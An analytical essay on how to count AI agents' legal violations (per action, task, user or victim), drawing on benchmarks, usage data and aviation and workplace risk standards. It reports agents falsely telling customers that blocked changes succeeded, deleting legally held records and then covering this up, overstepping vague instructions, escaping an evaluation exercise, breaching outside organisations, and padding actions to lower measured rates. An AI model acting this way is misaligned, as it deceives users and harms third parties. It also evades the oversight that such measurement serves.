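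The paper also reports that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. This follows from the model's assumptions that the risk level never falls, a violation is always possible, and the agent never stops. Real agents finish their tasks and stop, as the paper acknowledges, and 171 of the 357 actual runs ended without a violation. A violation is also eventually certain in the invented service, which has a constant hazard of one in a million, but a typical user would need 13 years to reach a 50% chance of one.

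A hazard above zero doesn't guarantee an eventual violation either. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves at every opportunity, the chance of a violation ever occurring stays below 2%. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a violation is certain if the hazard stays above a series of minimum values whose sum grows without limit. They also derive a version for finite episodes that doesn't require the opportunities to be independent. If the hazard is at least e at every opportunity, whatever has happened before, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − e)^n.

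Their experiment suggests one reason the hazard might rise. A user gives an agent a task along with a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email. The conversation moves on to harmless matters, and then the user asks the agent to resume the task. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule 1.0% of the time when the conversation in between was short, and 12.4% of the time when it lasted 56 to 160 turns. When the user repeated the rule along with the request to resume, the rate was 1.0% even after the long conversation. Length seems to have mattered only when the agent had to recall the rule from far back.

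The rules in that experiment came from the user, whereas a model learns about laws against fraud in training. But the facts that make an act illegal are often in the conversation. An agent that overlooks a customer's unsubscribe request from a hundred turns earlier may send an unlawful email even if its training covered that law.

An agent's earlier actions can also affect whether it commits a violation, even if those actions were allowed. In Tian and colleagues' tests, the model Nemotron-3.5 acted on a forbidden item in 5% of episodes when the earlier items were ordinary. The rate rose to 53% when the earlier items included a similar one whose restriction had been lifted, so that acting on it was correct. The model apparently treated its own correct decision as a precedent. Testing each request in a fresh session would miss this effect.

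Other results are mixed. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that agents' refusals of harmful requests shifted inconsistently as their context got longer. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a simulated attacker pushed agents into unsafe behaviour in 43.3% of 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns, and in 49.4% with a limit of ten. At a constant hazard, the ten-turn figure would have been about 76% if every conversation had used its full limit. Either the agents became harder to push, or some scenarios were easy for the attacker and others nearly impossible. Zhao found the same ambiguity in METR's curves.

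Watching one agent over months wouldn't necessarily show whether it was getting worse. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares email agents with and without a lasting memory and counts their violations as messages arrive. The counts also reflect changes in the messages, so a rise could mean either that the agent got worse or that later messages were more likely to lead to violations.

The hazard seems more likely to rise than fall during long episodes, at least where the agent has to remember facts or rules from much earlier. The size of the rise varies so much between models and tasks that no general correction to the formula seems justified. It is safer to test whole episodes of realistic length and count how many contain a violation.

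### Longer tasks

Even if the chance of a violation per action stays constant, the rate per task rises as tasks get longer. At one violation per million actions, a task of 50 actions has a 0.005% chance of containing a violation and a task of 5,000 actions has a 0.5% chance, though the agent is no worse at following the law. To keep the rate at 0.005% for the longer task, the developer would have to cut the rate per action to one in 100 million.

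The share of users affected in a year depends on how they respond. If they combine a hundred small jobs into one large one, the agent takes as many actions as before, and 5.1% of users are affected. If they hand over as many tasks as before, each a hundred times longer, the agent takes 5.2 million actions a year per user, and 99.4% are affected. A per-action certificate would remain valid in both cases.

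Tasks have been getting longer. METR measures an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that the agent completes with 50% success. When METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the best model's horizon was 59 minutes. In the newer of the two data releases Zhao analysed, ten models had horizons of at least 100 minutes. Even at the 207-day doubling time that METR reported in 2025, the horizon would grow a hundredfold in less than four years.

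If the number of actions grows roughly in line with human time, the step from 50 actions to 5,000 is a matter of years, though better tools could let an agent do more with each call. A certifier who had tested the agent only on 50-action tasks would not have observed any of the last 4,950 actions of a 5,000-action task, so the 0.5% would depend on assuming that the hazard stays at one in a million per action throughout.

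## Should a rate count actions or whole tasks?

An evaluator can divide an agent's violations by the number of tasks people gave it or by the number of actions recorded by the software that runs it. The choice sometimes changes which of two agents has the lower violation rate.

### The case for actions

Every tool call leaves a log entry, so counting actions doesn't require judging where one task ends and the next begins. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how engineers build agents, notes that these logs let people audit and replay an agent's decisions afterwards.

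Sometimes an evaluator only has data on single actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from the public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Anthropic's Claude models, and from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls individually. In Claude Code, it can link requests from start to finish, so it studied whole sessions. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

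Anthropic counted single actions in the API because it couldn't count anything larger. It acknowledges that it could not reconstruct how these actions combine into longer sequences, so a regulator who relied on the same data could calculate a rate per action but not per task.

Action logs also help developers find a violation, which is hard if an evaluator reports only that it occurred somewhere in a run of 300 tool calls. The order of the calls can also determine whether there was a violation at all. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, placed agents in a simulated company and blocked every change they tried to make to its records. Agents often told a customer that a blocked change had gone through. The researchers counted this as a false claim only if the agent could have known that the change was blocked. They did not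 count it if the agent sent the change and the message in the same turn, before the refusal came back. Applying that rule required a log of every call in order. But the researchers reported their results per run, so an evaluator can use action logs to find violations without dividing by actions.

The best argument for dividing by actions is that it makes long and short tasks comparable. At the same rate per action, a longer task is more likely to contain a violation, so a comparison by task might make a coding agent look far worse than a booking agent only because its tasks are longer.

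On this common scale, long jobs dominate the average. Anthropic warns that its sample of tool calls over-represents work that takes many calls in a row. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. If each coding job took 500 calls and every other job took 50 (both lengths are invented), coding would make up half of the calls but only one job in 11. A violation rate calculated from that sample would give coding as much weight as all other work combined.

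### Diluting the rate

Adding harmless actions lowers the violation rate per action. The hypothetical agent service takes 50 actions per task and commits one violation per million actions, which is one per 20,000 tasks. If the developer pads each task to 500 actions with harmless reads, such as reopening the same calendar page before every step, the agent still commits one violation per 20,000 tasks, but its rate per action falls to one in 10 million. If the certified threshold were one violation per 5 million actions, the agent would fail before the padding and pass after it.

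This can happen without anyone trying to cheat. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested agents on three office and technical tasks that nobody could complete within the documented rules. In one, the agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, which it could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. In another, it had to release software that the release manager had not yet approved. In the third, it had to provide a customer list that included people whose data the privacy policy barred it from sharing.

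The researchers then told the agents not to stop until they finished and repeated the message up to six times when an agent tried to stop early. Across three open-weight models, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 38.9% to 68.8%.

In a separate test on optimisation problems, the same prompting raised these models' tool calls from 12.8 to 32.5 per episode. If calls rose by as much in the tasks with rules, violating episodes fell from 3.0 to 2.1 per 100 tool calls. An evaluator who counted by action would then have concluded that the prompting made the agents more likely to follow the rules, even though it nearly doubled the share of episodes in which they broke one.

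A ban on padding with harmless actions would be hard to enforce, because careful agents also reread things. An agent that checks a contract three times before sending a payment is doing what its user would want, and each check lowers its violation rate per action.

### Episodes that end early

A violation can also change how many actions the agent goes on to take. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *MetaAct* while testing a method that turns rules into software guards, which block a forbidden action before the agent can carry it out. One of their tests used ScienceWorld, a text-based game about school science experiments. In some of its tasks, the agent must select the thermometer before selecting the object to measure. Getting the order wrong can end the game at once, so the agent takes no further actions. Agents broke the rule in 70% of episodes without a guard and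 in none with one.

Over 20 episodes, the unguarded agents took 220 actions and the guarded ones took 625, because the mistake often ended the game within a step or two. Episodes with a violation therefore added far fewer actions to the denominator than episodes without one. Because of this effect, which they call survivorship, Zhao and colleagues used the share of episodes with a violation as their main measure.

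The rate per action could be misleading if a guard let the game continue after the mistake but didn't prevent the mistake. Suppose the agent still makes it once in 14 of 20 episodes. Without the guard, that is 14 violations in 220 actions, or 6.4%. If the longer games with the guard bring the total to 625 actions, the rate drops to 2.2%, though the number of violations is the same.

Survival can also distort the comparison in the other direction, because an agent that keeps going has more time to break other rules. When Zhao and colleagues checked the guarded agents against all their rules, they found 78 apparent breaches, all of a rule against pointless repetition, such as looking around the same room again. They set these aside because that rule was the same with and without the new guard.

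Both measures led to the same conclusion in the other main test, a simulated online shop called WebShop. Each episode stops after at most 15 steps, so the agents took similar numbers of actions whether or not they broke a rule.

Real agents don't have a 15-step limit. If an agent makes a fraudulent payment and the bank freezes the account, its work stops there. An agent that commits the same fraud unnoticed carries on and takes thousands of lawful actions, so it ends up with a lower violation rate per action because it wasn't caught.

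An evaluator could stop counting at the first violation in each episode and divide the number of violations by the number of actions up to that point. This would treat the caught and uncaught agents equally, but it compares episodes of different lengths fairly only if the chance of a first violation is the same at every step. If most of the risk is in the first few steps, agents that get past them still add hundreds of low-risk actions to the denominator.

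### Counting only opportunities

One way to address the padding problem is to count only actions in which the agent could have broken the law. If one action in 1,000 is an opportunity to break it, one violation per million actions is one per 1,000 opportunities. Adding harmless reads doesn't change the rate per opportunity.

Many tests already count something close to opportunities. Sadon and colleagues built a feature that could lead an agent astray into each of their 41 tasks, and Lee and colleagues made their tasks impossible without a breach. Rates from such tests need converting before they can describe ordinary work:

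share of tasks with a violation = share of tasks with an opportunity × share of those in which the agent takes it

An agent that misbehaves in 22% of tasks with a trap would misbehave in 0.022% of ordinary tasks if one ordinary task in 1,000 contained a comparable trap. The one in 1,000 is a made-up figure. The true figure has to come from observing what people ask agents to do, because no laboratory test can supply it.

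Somebody also has to decide what counts as an opportunity. Sadon and colleagues used a mechanical rule for one kind. They planted misleading messages in the company's records and counted a run as exposed if the agent received text that appeared only in the planted message. This separates an agent that read the message and ignored it from one that never saw it. The rule works because the researchers wrote the misleading messages. Nobody plants the opportunities in a real company's records, so there is no list of them to search for.

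Another option is to count only actions that could change something. The Era benchmark's software already sorts every call into reads and possible changes, so a certifier could divide violations by the number of possible changes, and padding with reads would no longer lower the rate. But some violations are reads, such as opening files without authorisation. A developer could also pad with harmless changes, for instance by making the agent save a note after every step.

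Irreversible actions would be a narrower choice. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. (Claude made these ratings, and Anthropic can't tell which calls were part of a simulation.) If every violation were irreversible, one violation per million actions would be one per 8,000 irreversible actions. If one action in 1,000 is counted as an opportunity instead, the rate is one per 1,000 opportunities. The definition alone changes the rate by a factor of eight.

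A violation rate per opportunity can mislead because agents partly control how many opportunities they have to break the law. Suppose two agents each complete 10,000 tasks. One gets into 1,000 situations where it could break the law and does so ten times, a rate of 1%. The other asks its user for guidance early on, gets into only 100 such situations and breaks the law twice, a rate of 2%. The more cautious agent has twice the rate even though it committed a fifth as many violations.

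Agents can also create opportunities for violations that no evaluator listed. In AISI's incident, the task didn't call for any action against outsiders, and the agents found their own way out of the exercise. A rate per opportunity seems most useful for comparing models in a fixed test, where every model has the same opportunities. It is a poor basis for certifying an agent, since an agent could get a low rate by seeking out many opportunities that are easy to resist and resisting most of them.

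### The case for whole tasks

Maria decides whether to hand her whole trip to Lisbon over to the agent, not whether to allow each tool call, so the rate she needs is the share of tasks with a violation. Extra harmless actions within a task don't lower that rate.

Some violations are also visible only across a whole task or episode, like the three cash deposits that together evade a reporting rule. In one of the games that Singh and colleagues used to train agents, an agent could harvest eight units of wood per episode, and every unit after that was a violation. Harvesting the ninth unit looks the same as harvesting the first, so a reviewer who judged each action separately would find nothing wrong.

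Agents may also cover up a violation in a later step. One agent in the study by Lee and colleagues deleted records under a legal hold, then put entries with invented details back into the index. The second step alone would have looked like an ordinary database entry.

Counting by episode also reveals agents that obey a limit only on average. On the wood rule, Singh and colleagues compared two agents with similar game scores. The agent that had learned to keep its violations under a limit in each episode committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent that had learned to keep its average under a limit. One training run on this rule failed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap was much smaller in the game about killing harmless animals.

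Singh and colleagues argue that an average is the right target when a good episode can make up for a bad one, as with a limit on electricity use. But harm to a creature in one episode doesn't go away because the agent behaves well in the next. Under most laws, good behavior doesn't cancel a violation either, so a court wouldn't excuse one fraudulent booking because the agent made 99 honest ones.

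Whole tasks have three weaknesses of their own: they conceal repeated breaches, they differ in length, and developers can split them.

The share of tasks with a violation doesn't show how often an agent repeats violations within a task. Sadon and colleagues, for example, count a run once, however many violations it contains. The built-in records of the survival game that Singh and colleagues studied have a similar flaw, because they register only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode. Using those records would have made the most violent agents look better than they were, so the researchers counted every death. A certifier who sets a threshold for the share of tasks can also report the mean number of violations per task to show this repetition.

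A rate per turn would count every turn as one unit, however long it lasted. In Claude Code, Anthropic measures a turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes.

The number of turns also depends as much on how the user and agent interact as on the work itself. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns and new users about 5%. If an agent stops to ask three questions, it splits one long turn into four short ones, and a violation in one of them then affects a quarter of its turns instead of all of them. Separate rates for short, medium and long tasks would help, provided the certifier counts each assignment as one task, however many pauses it contains.

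Some work has no end. Monitoring email and alerting operators to urgent messages was among the most autonomous uses that Anthropic found. An agent that does this for a year has one task and one episode, so a certifier would have to divide its work into days or weeks to get a usable denominator.

An agent can hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which are other agents that it directs. If a lead agent divides every task among ten sub-agents and each assignment counts as a task, the denominator grows tenfold. If 1% of the original tasks contain a violation by one sub-agent, only 0.1% of the assignments do.

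Splitting a task among sub-agents can also hide a violation. If one sub-agent reads a customer's request to unsubscribe and another sends the next advertisement, neither log contains the whole breach. The safest rule is to count each assignment from a person as one task and attach every sub-agent's logs to it. This requires records that link the sub-agents' work, which Anthropic lacked for its API customers. If the sub-agents run on models from several developers, each developer may have only part of the record.

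The whole task is the better denominator for a threshold. A certifier can make up for its weaknesses with extra figures and better records. But a low rate per action might reflect good conduct, padding with extra actions, or luck in not getting caught, and a certifier can't tell which from the rate alone.

### Runs that drop out

An evaluator who uses runs as the denominator still has to decide which runs to include. Sadon and colleagues gave each of 19 models 41 tasks three times, for 2,337 runs. In 33 of these, the model produced no usable answer because of a formatting failure, a refusal to start, a provider error or a conversation that grew too long. The researchers excluded those runs and found violations in 918 of the remaining 2,304, or 40%, for all models together. The rate for the best four models was 22% to 24%.

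The table recalculates the rate for those four models and for Claude Fable 5.1, which had six unanswered runs.

| Model | Violated / answered | Unanswered | Rate as reported | Unanswered runs count as clean | Unanswered runs count as violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 / 120 | 3 | 21.7% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 / 123 | 0 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Nova Pro | 28 / 122 | 1 | 23.0% | 22.8% | 23.6% |
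| Gemini 4 Argon | 29 / 123 | 0 | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 / 117 | 6 | 38.5% | 36.6% | 41.5% |

Sadon and colleagues point out that leaving out unanswered runs favours models that refuse to start hard tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to start one task in all three attempts, and they note that counting these refusals as violations would make its rate 24%. But in that task, a user pressed the agent to purge records that the company's policy required it to keep, so refusing was correct. For a legal violation rate, the three refusals look like clean runs, and counting them that way would put Opus 5.5 at 21%.

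These shifts are small because only 1.4% of the runs dropped out. Decisions about the numerator mattered more. After a first version of the results, the researchers settled several unclear points about what counts as a violation. They reclassified 33 runs by nine models as violations, which raised Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22%.

Counting violations per answered run can also make an agent look good because it does very little. Nova Pro violated in 23% of its runs, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, but it completed the task correctly in only 30 runs, compared with Astra's 88. In another 64 runs, Nova Pro neither broke a rule nor completed the task. A user who needed 100 correct results from each agent would get about 93 violating runs with Nova Pro and 31 with Astra.

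Lee and colleagues excluded far more episodes, 254 in total, mostly because the model returned nothing even after retries. They never counted an excluded episode as safe. They report a full 288 episodes for each of four models but don't state how many they started. In the condition that prompted models to finish, 112 of 192 episodes (58.3%) contained a violation. If 42 of the excluded episodes, about a sixth, had come from this condition, counting them as safe would have lowered the rate to 47.9%, and counting them as violations would have raised it to 65.8%.

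Leaving out blank responses is reasonable if they have nothing to do with the behaviour under test, but the change being tested may itself make one version of an agent fail more often than another. In Lee and colleagues' optimisation test, agents with the extra prompting ran for longer, and 24 of their episodes hit the time limit. The researchers scored these episodes as zero because dropping them would have exaggerated the benefit of the prompting.

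Some evaluators also exclude runs in which an agent decides not to act, which can reverse a ranking. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 69 routine technical jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a software project. They worded each job in 32 ways, many of them vague about what to do or what to do it to. An agent overstepped if it acted on the wrong object or did more than the job required. The last column in the table is the share of runs with an overstep divided by the share in which the agent acted.

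| Agent software and model | Acted | Overstepped, share of all runs | Overstepped, share of runs in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 ranked worst of the five models when measured over all runs, but tied for best when measured over only the runs in which the agent acted. It asked the user a question in under 2% of runs, whereas Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% or 45%, depending on the software around it. Dividing by the runs with an action does not count asking in Haiku's favor. The study's abstract gives the range of 55.8% to 67.8% as a share of "runs", but the introduction specifies runs in which the agent acted.

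An agent often avoids breaking the law by asking a question or refusing, so a certifier should keep those runs in the denominator and count them as clean. When a run fails for technical reasons, nobody knows what the agent would have done, so the certifier could publish two rates, one counting all failed runs as clean and the other counting them all as violations.

The two would usually be close with violation rates of 20% or 50%, but they might not be with a threshold of 1% of tasks. If a test of 1,000 runs had five violations and the same dropout rate as the Era benchmark, 14 runs would be missing. The agent's rate could then be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.9%, so whether it passed would depend on the missing runs.

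## When should a rate count users or the people affected?

A rate per user over a stated period measures how likely a user is to have an agent break the law on their behalf. But it doesn't count people the agent harms who aren't its users, such as the 5,000 people who receive an unlawful email from one firm's agent.

### A share of users in what period?

If violations are independent and every user faces the same risk, violations in the hypothetical service affect 0.014% of its users in a day, 0.1% in a week, 5.1% in a year and 41% in ten years. If the certified threshold were "1% of users" with no stated period, the developer could pass by reporting the weekly figure and omitting the yearly one.

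A year seems like a sensible default because some legal duties are seasonal. An agent that prepares tax returns has most of its chances to break tax law in the few weeks before the deadline, so an evaluator who measured a weekly rate in another month would miss nearly all of them.

The share of users affected also depends on how much each person uses the agent. Suppose a developer offers a free trial that brings in another 10 million users, each of whom tries the agent for one task and never returns. Violations rise only from 520,000 to 520,500 a year, but the share of users affected in a year falls from 5.1% to 2.5%.

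Heavy users push the rate up. If a tenth of the original 10 million users gave the agent ten times as much work, 8.6% of all users would be affected in a year, although the agent would be no more likely to break the law in any given action. The rate also depends on how a user is defined, because a firm with 1,000 employees on one account counts as a single user and would almost certainly have at least one violation a year.

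### One week of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses two denominators for the same phenomenon. It estimates the share of weekly active users and the share of messages that show possible signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. These figures describe what users wrote, not unlawful acts or mistakes by ChatGPT. The last column assumes roughly 800 million weekly users, the total The Decoder used when it reported the estimates.

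| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

The two percentages in the first row use different definitions. For users, OpenAI counted only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but for messages it also counted implicit signs and suicidal thoughts more generally. With matching definitions, the gap between the two shares would be wider.

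The other two rows are easier to compare. For psychosis or mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. If these users write as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs. But the share of messages, 0.01%, is heavily rounded, so the true fraction could be from about one in 15 to one in four.

The share of messages alone was not enough to work out the share of users. As OpenAI noted in a later post about such conversations, the signals can be spread across several messages, so a conversation may be worrying even if no single message is.

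The weekly figures don't determine the yearly ones either. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the share over a year would still be 0.15%, or 1.2 million people. If each week's group were a new random sample of the same 800 million users, the share would be 7.5%, or 60 million people. The actual share is presumably somewhere in between.

OpenAI warns that its system flags some harmless conversations, and compares this to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A per-user rate makes the problem worse because each user has many chances to be flagged by mistake. If the hypothetical service's monitor caught every violation but also wrongly flagged one lawful action in 100,000, 41% of users would get at least one false flag over a year, compared with the 5.1% who had a real violation.

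OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* similarly warns developers who build agents with its models that a flag means somebody needs to review the agent's actions, not that the user broke a policy or the agent disobeyed. A certifier who wants a rate per user therefore needs people to check the flags, or at least a large random sample of them.

### Many users once, or a few users often

Criminologists have a related problem with crime rates. A city's crime rate can rise because more people commit crimes or because the same offenders commit more of them. *Criminal Careers and "Career Criminals"* (Blumstein, Cohen, Roth and Visher, 1986), a report for the US National Research Council, separated the two. **Participation** is the share of a population that commits at least one crime in a given period, and **frequency** is the number of crimes per active offender in that period. For an agent's users,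 participation is the share affected by at least one violation, and frequency is the number of violations per affected user. Multiplying the two gives the mean number of violations per user.

The service's 520,000 violations a year could come from 520,000 users with one each (a participation of 5.2% and a frequency of 1) or from 5,200 users with 100 each (a participation of 0.052% and a frequency of 100).

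The two cases call for different remedies. In the first, most users, like Maria with her student fare, probably never asked for anything illegal, so suspending their accounts would punish them for the agent's conduct. The developer has to retrain the agent or block the unlawful actions. In the second, many of the 5,200 users may be trying to get the agent to break the law, so closing their accounts could remove most of the violations.

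The spam program AkiraBot is a real case of high frequency. It used an OpenAI model to write a different message for each recipient. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* reports that the messages reached more than 80,000 websites in four months. The spammers had tried over 400,000 sites, according to the summary in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI revoked their account after the security firm SentinelOne told it about the spam. AkiraBot was an ordinary program that called a language model, not an agent in the full sense, but an agent could do the same work. In a rate per user, that one account would count the same as Maria's.

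OpenAI has found that scammers often respond to a ban by starting again with some changes to avoid detection. If they open a new account each time, one persistent offender looks like several occasional ones, so the participation figure is too high and the frequency figure too low. Counting whole operations avoids this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts networks, and reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 since February 2024. But a network can have two people or two hundred, so the number of networks can't simply be divided by the number of users.

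To tell which of the two cases it has, a developer can look for users with more violations than chance would produce. If every user of the hypothetical service had the same risk, about 13,000 of the 10 million would have two or more violations in a year, and only about 225 would have three or more. If the developer found 5,200 users with 100 each, it could rule out chance, but it couldn't conclude that they were criminals. They might work in a trade with a licensing law that the agent always gets wrong, or they might use the agent far more than others. To find out, a reviewer would have to read their requests.

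### People who never used the agent

When Maria's agent falsely claims that she is a student, the airline loses money. Many laws protect people other than the user, so an agent's violations will often harm someone else. A rate per user counts those victims only indirectly, if at all.

Sometimes there are no users to count. After agents running on its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed what else its agents had done online. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports the company's account that the activity arose while it was training and evaluating models. A rate per user would have left out all of these violations, because the agents weren't working for users.

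In its update of 25 September 2026, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties. By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The company expected to send more notices.

A notice doesn't prove that an agent broke in. OpenAI started with cases in which its models "may have" bypassed security controls or made a service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website. It also uses the term "agent spam" for agents posting material on other people's sites, which somebody then has to clean up. SiliconANGLE reports that in September OpenAI was still contacting parties that its models had affected in less significant ways. An evaluator therefore can't use 100 as the numerator of a violation rate, because the notices may range from acts that would be crimes if a human had done them to posts that only clutter a web page.

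Later totals count incidents rather than victims. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had described 19 incidents on a public page by mid-October. When California sued the company on 16 November, the state's attorney general spoke of "80 known incidents", according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier count of 100 victims, because one incident can affect several organisations and the same organisation can be affected more than once.

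Counting organisations also hides how much happened to each. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a single public wiki. The wiki counts as one victim, however many edits its moderators had to undo. In the conference mailing, by contrast, a single tool call reached 5,000 recipients.

A certifier would do better to count affected people and organisations separately than to add them together, because an incident at one organisation can affect any number of people. In one incident Forlini describes, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Perhaps no individual was affected if the files contained only bed numbers, but the same download could have affected millions if they had contained patient records.

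The people affected by a violation can include users. OpenAI found 53 instances in which agents had uploaded user-provided images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. The number of people affected could be lower than 53 if some users had several images posted, or higher if the images showed other people.

Victims are much harder to count than users. A developer has a list of its users, but it learns about victims only by searching its logs or hearing from them. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data. The number of victims it finds will depend partly on how thoroughly it searches. A developer may also learn of an incident months after it happens. OpenAI added four June incidents to its page in October, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September. A rate for June published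 in early July would have missed those three. A certifier could wait several months before treating a period's count as final, and correct it later if new victims turn up.

To turn the count into a rate, somebody must also decide who could have been a victim. Dividing 100 organisations by every organisation with a website would give a tiny, useless rate, because the agents never contacted most of them. The number of organisations whose systems the agents contacted would be a better denominator for break-ins, and a developer could get it from the agents' network logs. For fraud or defamation, it's less clear who was exposed.

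### Individual and societal risk

Regulators of dangerous industries have long dealt with people who bear a risk without choosing it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies from a hazard in a year. Societal risk includes the chance that a single accident kills many people.

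| HSE's guideline | Level |
|---|---|
| Individual risk, upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Individual risk, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Individual risk, broadly acceptable for both | Below 1 in a million a year |
| One accident killing 50 or more people, upper limit | 1 in 5,000 a year |

Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, HSE tolerates a risk only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

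A low risk per person can still add up to many deaths, because the total is the risk multiplied by the number of people exposed. If one hazard gave each of the UK's roughly 69 million people a 1 in a million risk of death per year, about 69 would die from it annually. Similarly, suppose each of the hypothetical service's 520,000 violations harms a different person in a population of 500 million. Each person's chance of being harmed in a year is then only about 1 in 1,000, but 520,000 people are harmed.

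HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 people covers a harm that the expected number of deaths doesn't measure. Suppose a chemical plant has 50,000 neighbours and a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 of them. The risk to an average neighbour is 1 in 5 million a year, well within the broadly acceptable range, and the expected number of deaths is only 0.01 a year. But the plant is still at the limit for societal risk. HSE is stricter here because one disaster with 50 deaths causes more public alarm, and damages trust in the authorities more, than 50 separate deaths.

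A certifier can't copy these numbers, because they concern deaths and most violations by an agent will be far less serious. But the distinction between workers and the public seems worth borrowing. HSE allows workers ten times the risk it allows the public, who have the risk imposed on them. An agent's users choose to use it and get the benefits, while the people it defrauds or spams do neither. So there's a good case for a stricter limit on harm to outsiders than on violations that harm only the user.

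HSE's approach to individual risk also solves the problem of light and heavy users. HSE often calculates the risk for a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it, instead of averaging over everybody. A certifier could likewise define a standard user who gives the agent 20 tasks a week for a year and calculate the rate for that person. Adding ten million free-trial users wouldn't change that rate. For outsiders, the hypothetical person might be a volunteer who moderates a wiki that anyone can edit, since agents can reach it far more easily than a private company's records.

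## Which units do existing safety rules use, and why?

HSE states its limits for individual risk per person per year. Other safety rules divide by flight hours, driving hours or the number of times a safety system has to act. These choices usually have good reasons, but each leaves something out.

### Journeys, hours and kilometres

Travel statistics show how much can depend on the unit. These are death rates for travellers in the UK between 1990 and 2000:

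| Transport | Deaths per billion journeys | Deaths per billion hours | Deaths per billion kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 4 | 11 | 0.4 |
| Rail | 20 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Car | 40 | 130 | 3.1 |
| On foot | 40 | 220 | 54.2 |
| Air | 117 | 31 | 0.05 |

Per kilometre, flying was eight times safer than taking the bus and about 60 times safer than driving. Per journey, it was 29 times more dangerous than the bus and three times more dangerous than the car. Per hour, it was more dangerous than the bus but safer than the car.

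The ranking reverses because flights are much longer than car or bus trips. Dividing deaths per journey by deaths per kilometre gives the average trip length, which was about 2,300 km by air, 13 km by car and 10 km by bus. An average flight was as long as about 180 car trips, so it could be riskier than a single car trip and still be far safer per kilometre.

Someone who has to get from London to Rome should compare death rates per kilometre, because the distance is roughly the same however they travel. Someone who would stay at home without a flight may care more about the death rate per journey. Airlines tend to quote deaths per kilometre in their publicity, while their insurers tend to use deaths per journey.

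The rate per kilometre can also be misleading. Each person who boarded the Space Shuttle had about a 1.7% chance of dying on that flight. But the Shuttle spent days in orbit at roughly 28,000 km/h, so its death rate was about 2.5 per billion kilometres, slightly lower than for a British car. All the deaths happened during launch or re-entry, and the millions of kilometres in between lowered the rate without making the flight any safer. Similarly, an agent that rereads the same calendar page before every step lowers its violation rate per action without committing fewer violations.

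### One in a billion per flight hour

Aircraft designers measure the risk of failure per flight hour. A failure, or combination of failures, is catastrophic if it would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely, and its average probability should be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this number to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s.

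British regulators at the time put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them, so they concluded that all such faults together should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

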